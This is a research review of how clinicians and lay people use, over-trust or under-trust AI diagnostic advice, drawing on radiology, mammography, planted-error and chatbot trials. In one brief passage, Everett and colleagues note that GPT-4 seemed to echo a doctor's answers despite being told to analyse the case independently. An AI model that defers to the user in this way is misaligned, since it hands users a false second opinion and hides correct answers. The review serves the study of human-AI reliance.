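| Panel, present above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Panel, only cases where its average was clearly above or below 50% | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Panel's average probability, with no cut-off | – | −0.6 | −0.7 |
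| Other participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

Measured against the other participants' judgements, the AI was no longer better than most radiologists. These standards may favour the participants, who could share habits that the specialists don't have, but the figure of 78% does depend on the panel. The finding that the AI's predictions gave no substantial help on average depends less on the choice of standard. Only one standard gives an improvement that is even borderline significant, of 0.6 points. The benefit of the clinical history disappears when the standard comes from people who saw only the X-ray, so some of that benefit may arise because radiologists who have read the history agree more with other people who have read it.

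The evidence that radiologists discounted the AI is also weaker than the evidence that they ignored the overlap. The estimate of *b* = 0.26 uses the radiologists' reported probabilities without adjustment. When the researchers adjusted these in one check to match how often the panel found an abnormality, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement, so the discount almost vanished. The version of the equation that leaves out the overlap still fitted much better than the others.

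Both findings also depend on the assumption, which the data cannot confirm, that the probabilities a radiologist stated fully record the evidence she had in common with the AI. The researchers never observe what she noticed in an X-ray, and if she noticed something that those probabilities don't reflect, the estimate of the ideal reader is off. They registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis. Agarwal and colleagues first released the study in July 2023 as a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which does not peer-review its working papers, and have revised it since.

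The result might also be different in a hospital today. CheXpert is seven years old, and the radiologists saw its output as a list of probabilities. They worked remotely on old cases, so their decisions could not affect patients. Still, they were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who first read these X-rays in practice. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. The effect also varied between radiologists. With the AI, 48% of them improved, and experience did not reliably predict which ones. The researchers call it an open question whether the results extend to generative AI.

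### Trials of assisted reading in clinics

In breast screening, several trials with real patients have found that radiologists do better with AI. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). That difference could be due to chance, but it was enough to show that AI support was not substantially worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening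 Mammography* (2026), a review of the field, reports that screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading for radiologists.

MASAI differs from the chest X-ray experiment in ways that could explain its better result. It measured success by the cancers that doctors later diagnosed, not by a panel's opinion of an image. Its AI helped radiologists spot cancers and also decided how many would read each mammogram, with one for most women and two for those with the highest risk scores. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from this delegation and how much from the help with spotting cancers. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows that radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but can't rule out that the AI alone would have done better still.

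AI-STREAM, a South Korean study, came closer to measuring the effect of assistance by itself. *The AI-STREAM Study* reports that radiologists read the mammograms of 24,543 women without AI and then again with it, and made the final decision themselves. They found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.01 without it, and did not call back significantly more women for further tests with the AI. Some of that gain could come from reading the mammograms a second time, the same problem that affected the radiologists who read 50 chest X-rays twice. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports that two other studies, also without random assignment, found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI support.

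ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier trial covered by the same review as MASAI, is the only one of these breast-screening studies that allows a direct comparison with the AI alone. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while the AI alone found 2% fewer, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The combination therefore did at least as well as the AI alone at finding cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and that a group then discussed the suspicious cases. No radiologist therefore had to decide how much weight to give the AI before forming her own view.

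Mammography AI may also be better than the chest X-ray system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that a recent program reached an AUC of 0.93, about the same as its competitors. It suggests that accuracy may have plateaued and that the remaining challenge is to find the best way to combine AI and radiologists.

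AI helps radiologists less with other kinds of scan. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI in detecting colorectal liver metastases on contrast-enhanced CT* (2026), six radiologists looked for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. They found 78% of the tumours without AI and 79% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in ordinary practice at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. Moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Because AI was available on every day of the trial, its output could also be compared with the radiology reports, and the two disagreed on 30.3% of the 93,326 X-rays.

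Of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, 450 had an X-ray that both the AI and the radiology report had marked as abnormal. Another 53 had an abnormal result from the AI and a normal report, and 22 had the reverse. The 53 waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, against 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had marked as abnormal. Radiologists may have discounted correct warnings in some of these 53 cases. But the AI could mark an X-ray as abnormal for reasons unrelated to the cancer, and it gave many false alarms. Among the X-rays on which the two disagreed, expert reviewers rejected 11,284 of the 19,215 opacities the AI had reported. Woznitza and colleagues warn that so many false alarms can make radiologists lose trust in the AI and so dismiss its correct warnings too.

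## Accepting wrong output: clinicians given mistaken advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite error and act on AI output that is wrong. Researchers usually study this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong AI advice and measuring how much their accuracy drops.

### How a wrong answer gets through

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a breathless patient, and the model wrongly answers that it is pneumonia, with a neat paragraph about the fever, the cough and the shadow on the X-ray. If she hasn't settled on a diagnosis yet, nothing in her own thinking conflicts with the answer. She can't see directly that it is wrong, so she judges it by how well it reads, how long, detailed and confident it is, and whether it gives reasons or sources. She could check it against a guideline or order another test, but that takes time, and the more convincing the answer, the less worthwhile a check seems.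 If she doesn't check, the wrong diagnosis goes into the patient's notes. Unless she later finds out, she will trust the next answer just as much.

These cues help only if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, and a language model can write fluent, detailed reasons for either. People still rely on them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which several participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluency makes doctors accept more errors, but notes that none of the studies it found tested this directly.

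The evidence on skipped checks comes mostly from outside medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded people's mouse and keyboard activity. Those who resisted the misinformation tended to read the task carefully first, check the response and then work more independently. Those who absorbed more of it kept going back to the chatbot's text, sometimes hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway, and copied whole paragraphs, according to a summary of the experiment in *Hallucinations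 in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

### Length and stated confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how two of these cues affect people's judgement. They showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers with short explanations and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now at least two years old.

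The researchers compared people's ratings with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots don't normally display. They again used the AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. The models' probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The ratings from people who read the explanations had an AUC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing (0.5). The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely mistakes that readers didn't get.

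In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. People were most confident after long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

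People gave lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people got better at spotting doubtful answers. Their own exam answers did not improve, though, because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Overall, they scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% alone.

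### Trials with planted errors

Doctors know more about medicine than these participants knew about the exam subjects, so they might catch more errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. Between April 2022 and January 2023, before chatbots were common, they tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

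MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that clinicians judged cases in a fixed order, first two without AI, then six with an AI's predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

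Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used a chatbot instead. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a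 doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Trial | Without AI | Sound advice | Flawed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, prediction only | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, prediction with explanation | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| Qazi and colleagues, GPT-4o | not measured | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |

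The gap in the last row is 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on the three with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. All of the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

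The trial by Qazi and colleagues also does not show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than they would have been alone, because both groups had ChatGPT. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, provides a rough baseline. Doctors with similar training scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they also had a language model. Compared with the 42.6% baseline, even the group that received errors did well. But the doctors given sound advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues scored 13 points higher than the doctors with a model in the other trial, perhaps because their cases were easier, so the baseline may not carry over.

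A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. One group of doctors saw a colour-coded accuracy rating beside each recommendation, averaged from the assessments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the group that saw the recommendations alone. The trial shows that doctors benefit from a cue that is more closely tied to whether the answer is right. It doesn't measure how much the errors lowered scores, because all 72 doctors received them.

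Some of the harm is not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

### Whether explanations and citations help people catch errors

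US regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could protect clinicians from a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tried to give explanations the best possible chance of doing so, using ones for the biased predictions that pointed to parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. One showed the model using low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told MDedge that the team had expected clinicians to notice and ignore the prediction. But the explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, and the true effect could be zero, since the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2.

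Written explanations can be more persuasive than highlighted images. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors. A model can justify a wrong answer as easily as a right one. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, for example, the model first chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it when prompted again.

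Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

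| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning and one-sided arguments each raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points but hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that both make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Arguments for and against the answer look most promising. People who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the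 answer, though they still accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

Participants' own ratings are the clearest sign of misplaced trust in this experiment. When they rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time, and 44% of those accepted answers were wrong.

Citations might work better, because a reader can compare the source with the claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied citations using errors that the model made by itself. Forty-six doctors who treat skin conditions, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. After judging whether each passage supported the model's answer, they could change their own. The model was Llama 4 Scout, a 2025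 model that anyone can download and run, and it was connected to a search system.

The model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors thought at least one citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer switched to the model's correct answer in 77% of cases when they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% when they didn't.

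The same cue misled doctors when the model was wrong. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they believed a citation supported it. Doctors who believed the model had such support switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (65%) as when it was right (77%).

These figures come from few cases, and the researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive. A doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have seen its citations as more supportive. If so, the citations did not cause all of the switching. Every doctor saw citations, so it is unclear how they would have responded to the same answers without them.

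### Below one's own score and below the model's

Accepting wrong advice can make clinicians score lower than they would unassisted, but it cannot by itself make them score lower than the model. Trials that plant errors in the advice are little help in comparing clinicians with the model, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows both comparisons. Their counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92.

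| | Model right (644) | Model wrong (92) | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 73% | 52% | 71% |
| Doctors with the model | 90% | 34% | 83% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |

When the model was wrong, doctors' accuracy fell from 52% to 34%, and they gave up 17 right answers. But they gained far more when the model was right, so overall they scored 12 points higher with it. Some of that gain could come from thinking about each question a second time.

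The doctors still scored 5 points lower than the model. They got 67 answers wrong that the model had right, and 31 right that the model had wrong. In 61 of the 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the model's. If they had rejected all the wrong advice, they would have scored 85%, still below the model. If they had adopted every right answer that contradicted their own, they would have scored 91%. In this experiment, accepting wrong advice made some of the doctors' first answers worse, but rejecting right advice kept their score below the model's.

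### Whether people catch rare errors more often

One objection to planted-error trials is that they contain far more errors than a good model would make. Jabbour and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues each planted errors in half of the cases that came with AI advice. By contrast, the model that Chanda and colleagues gave to doctors was wrong in one decision in eight, and GPT-5 got only 7% wrong when they tested it on a larger set of dermatology questions.

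The average loss in a planted-error trial overstates the average loss in practice, where errors are rarer. If doctors lose 28 points on each flawed case, errors in half of the cases lower their overall average by 14 points, but errors in one case in 20 lower it by only 1.4. This assumes that they accept wrong answers equally often at both error rates. On the same assumption, the gains and losses of the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues would have cancelled out if about one prediction in five had been biased, since they gained 2.9 points from ordinary predictions and lost 11.3 from biased ones.

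Clinicians may be more likely to miss an AI's mistakes when they are rare than when an experiment plants them. A doctor who has caught several mistakes in a morning will probably check the next answer more carefully, while one who has seen none for weeks may stop checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that fits this idea. The first ten AI suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to below 50%, even among the most experienced. But every radiologist saw the same reliable start, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed to the drop.

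People may also fail to notice how often a model is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants received advice that was wrong every time and no feedback on their answers. By the final trials, the model was still changing the minds of 89% of those who had been unsure of their own answer and 44% of those who had been confident. Reliance was high from the first trial, so people did not need a good track record to trust the model. Reliance fell to roughly chance (21%) only when people were confident in their own answer and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful.

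If clinicians behave similarly, a high error rate makes them more cautious only when they find out about the errors. The doctors in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues never learned whether the model had been right. Without feedback, the loss from each wrong answer may not depend much on how common wrong answers are.

Real errors may also be harder for doctors to catch than errors that researchers plant without regard to difficulty, because models can fail more often on questions that doctors also find hard. Doctors alone were right 52% of the time on the questions that Llama 4 Scout got wrong, compared with 73% on the questions it got right. However, a doctor who would have been wrong anyway does no worse by following wrong advice, so each real error may do less damage.

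*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs in 10%.

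## Picking the right answer out of a chatbot conversation: doctors and patients

In the trials with planted errors, researchers chose the advice each clinician saw. Someone who uses a chatbot has to get the answer through conversation. She describes the problem, the model suggests one or more answers, she accepts some of them, and then she decides what to do. A right answer can be lost at any of these four steps.

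Suppose a man has a sudden, severe headache, which can mean bleeding around the brain. He may describe the pain without mentioning how fast it started. The model may then suggest only migraine and stress, as it may even with a complete description. If it does list a bleed among several causes, he may settle on migraine because his sister gets them. Or he may take the possibility of a bleed seriously and still wait until Monday to see a doctor. When researchers test a model alone, they give it a complete description and score its own answer, so the test excludes errors patients make by leaving out details or picking the wrong suggestion.

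### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, followed most of this chain in a University of Oxford study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on which health service the patient needed in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a service, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

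Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

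| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average of three) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | at most about 48% | no significant difference from people with a model |

The 48% figure comes from the odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times as high for people using their usual sources as for people using a chatbot. On that task, people with a chatbot scored at least 60 percentage points below the models alone and also did worse than people without one. In choosing a service, they scored at least 12 points below the models and no better than people without a chatbot. The four groups together chose the right service 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

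### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the models mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average, about 69%, is 26 points lower than the models scored alone. Users then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so in at least another 34% of cases the model mentioned one but the user didn't.

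Users therefore adopted a right suggestion at most half of the time. If they had always adopted it, they would have scored 69%. If the models had suggested a relevant condition as often as they did alone, and users had adopted only half of those suggestions, the score would have been about 48%. On these figures, users' choices among the suggestions lowered scores more than whatever went wrong earlier in the conversation.

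To find out what went wrong earlier, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

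The models made mistakes too. In two cases, a model gave a right answer at first and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". GPT-4o also gave opposite advice to two people with the same headache scenario, telling one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the difference, though the researchers present it as inconsistency.

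Users were poor at choosing between the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average in their final answers, and 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two users seem to have trusted the chatbot because it resembled a person, and one of them mentioned how confident it seemed. But another held back information to test the model's suggestions, and some users redirected the conversation after the model made a mistake.

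The split of 26 points before the suggestion and at least 34 after it is only a rough guide to how much came from omitted information and how much from misjudgement:

- Some of the 26 points come from the models' mistakes, and in a conversation users did not always ask for a list of conditions.
- Some of the 34 points may come from people who noticed the right condition but did not bother to write it down. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage.
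- A vague description can also lead to a vague list of suggestions, which is harder to choose from. In that case, an omission at the start shows up as a loss at the end.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. That is much better than real people did, but still 34 points below the models alone, so part of the loss seems to come from spreading a case over a conversation. The loss in choosing a service can't be broken down this way, because the researchers counted the conditions that came up but not the services the models recommended.

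The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully, or may panic and leave more out. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether users would benefit or the gap would widen.

### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors know which details matter and can judge whether a diagnosis makes sense, so they might be expected to miss fewer of a chatbot's right answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 US doctors in November and December 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

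Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all the parts without knowing which group a doctor was in.

Across 244 completed cases, doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated gain was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points more than the doctors who could use it. That score comes from only 18 answers (three attempts at each of the six cases), so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. The interval for its lead over doctors without GPT-4 runs from 2 to 30 points.

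The scoring may have helped GPT-4. A missing answer earned no points, so a doctor who knew that a symptom counted against a diagnosis but didn't write it down got no credit. GPT-4 could fill in every box in seconds, while the doctors had limited time.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the difference in prompts may explain the gap. They refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the doctors received no training. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, said that only a fraction of the doctors realised they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer (Advisory Board, 2024). Many treated ChatGPT like a search engine.

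If leaving out information caused the shortfall, doctors who pasted in the whole case should have scored higher. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, checked this in the chat logs for 95 cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues and 158 from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial in which 92 doctors made treatment decisions about patients whose details appeared in stages. They sorted the cases by whether the doctor had entered the whole case, selected parts, a summary or only short queries. Entering the whole case and typing short queries were the most common approaches. None of the four was associated with higher scores, although the researchers had expected more information to help.

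This is evidence against omission as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. The doctors chose their own approach, and they may have pasted in the whole case more often when they found it hard, which would hide a benefit of doing so.

The other possibility is that doctors saw good suggestions and did not use them. Goh and colleagues did not measure this. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two further explanations, which it describes as untested: doctors stuck to their first idea, or they dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors who had worked on similar cases with GPT-4, and some of their answers fit these explanations. Several used short queries when they already had a clear idea of the answer and needed only a few facts. One wanted to see whether the data supported an idea before letting a computer suggest a diagnosis.

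In cases like these, omitting information and trusting the model too little are hard to tell apart. A doctor who asks only about the diagnosis she favours leaves out most of the case because she relies on her own judgement, so the model has no chance to propose another. The data from this trial therefore can't show how much of the 16-point gap each problem explains. They suggest only that incomplete input explains less of it than Goh and colleagues first thought.

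### Later trials in which doctors gained

Doctors have gained more from language models in several later trials. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the cases and scoring from Goh and colleagues with 70 doctors. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to form its own opinion, compare it with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on each. A team member first showed participants how to paste in the whole case. One group consulted the model from the start, while the other answered first and then pasted in their answers along with the case.

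*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, tested 60 doctors. All of them had completed at least 10 hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and judging its output, according to the registration by Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. The trial's scores served as a baseline for the planted-error trial in Pakistan.

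*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors given AI help first answered alone, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the three the doctor listed.

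| Trial and model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | How the case reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | Doctors entered what they chose |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, consulted first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | Doctors pasted in the whole case |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, consulted second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | Doctors pasted in the whole case and their own answers |
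| *The impact of large language models*, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | – | Trained doctors consulted the chatbot themselves |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Doctors saw fixed suggestions and entered nothing |

Everett and colleagues report that the AI alone scored 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. Either way, the doctors using it scored within a few points of it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The cases and scoring match those of the earlier trial, and doctors without AI scored almost the same in both, so much of the larger gain probably came from how doctors worked with the model.

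It is less clear which change helped. Comparing the doctor's opinion with the model's may not explain the improvement, because doctors who consulted the model first, for whom that comparison was optional, did at least as well as those who consulted it second. Pasting in the whole case was not associated with higher scores in the earlier chat logs. Two other differences may have contributed. The special instructions made the model give five ranked diagnoses instead of three, and at least a third of these doctors already used AI often, compared with 12% of the doctors who had GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

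In the version where doctors answered first, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. If the model repeats a mistake from the doctor's message, she gets what looks like a second opinion and never sees a right answer that the model would have given alone.

The Pakistani trial had the largest gain, 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. Training may have helped, but both groups had taken the course, so this trial can't isolate its effect either. Doctors without the model also scored far lower than the American doctors, which left more room for improvement.

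The kidney trial gives the clearest estimate of what doctors lose by misjudging output, because they could not leave out information. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

The percentages imply about 272 answers in the AI group, so the 93 missed corrections lowered the doctors' score by about 34 points relative to GPT-5's. Doctors made up roughly 15 of those points by being right where GPT-5 was wrong, which left them about 20 points below the model. Nearly all of this shortfall came from underreliance, as it did for the dermatologists who rejected correct answers from Llama 4 Scout.

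The kidney trial doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with a web search, because the doctors without AI had no other resources to consult. The doctors with AI scored 25.4% on their first answers, compared with 37.2% for the doctors without it, possibly because they knew help was coming and tried less hard. Their rise from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore overstates what GPT-5 added, and the 20-point difference between the groups is the fairer measure.

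Other trials suggest that doctors gain when someone makes sure the model's suggestions reach them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors improved their answers on five cases of rare blood disease after reading the models' candidate diagnoses, but there was no comparison group to show whether a second look alone would have helped. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, staff made sure that students entered every detail and used a standard prompt. The researchers say this may have made the model look better than it would in ordinary use.

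But seeing a model's suggestions does not guarantee that doctors will do better. In a radiology trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw the model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher than doctors without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance.

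## Checking an answer by questioning the model or searching the web

People without medical training can't compare a chatbot's medical suggestion with what they already know, as doctors can, so they have to check it by asking the model more questions or looking for evidence elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues tested both approaches on questions that few of their participants could answer alone. Their experiments are part of research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

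### Questioning the model

In the chat experiment whose figures served as the earlier worked example, people scored 0.71 with help from GPT-3.5, which scored 0.75 alone. Each person answered four questions, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before the chat, participants gave the probability that each option was right. These first answers were correct 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When participants said they were doing more than guessing, they were still right only 60% of the time.

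The instructions explained that the model was right most of the time but not always, and taught participants several ways to question it. They could ask about specific facts before asking the question itself, put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, ask for its reasoning, or reset the conversation to remove its earlier answers from the context. They could not look anything up elsewhere, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

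After talking with the model, participants moved towards the answer it had given when the researchers asked it directly. The average shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 82% confidence in that answer when it was right, and from 50% to 69% when it was wrong. So the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but also made them considerably more confident in wrong answers.

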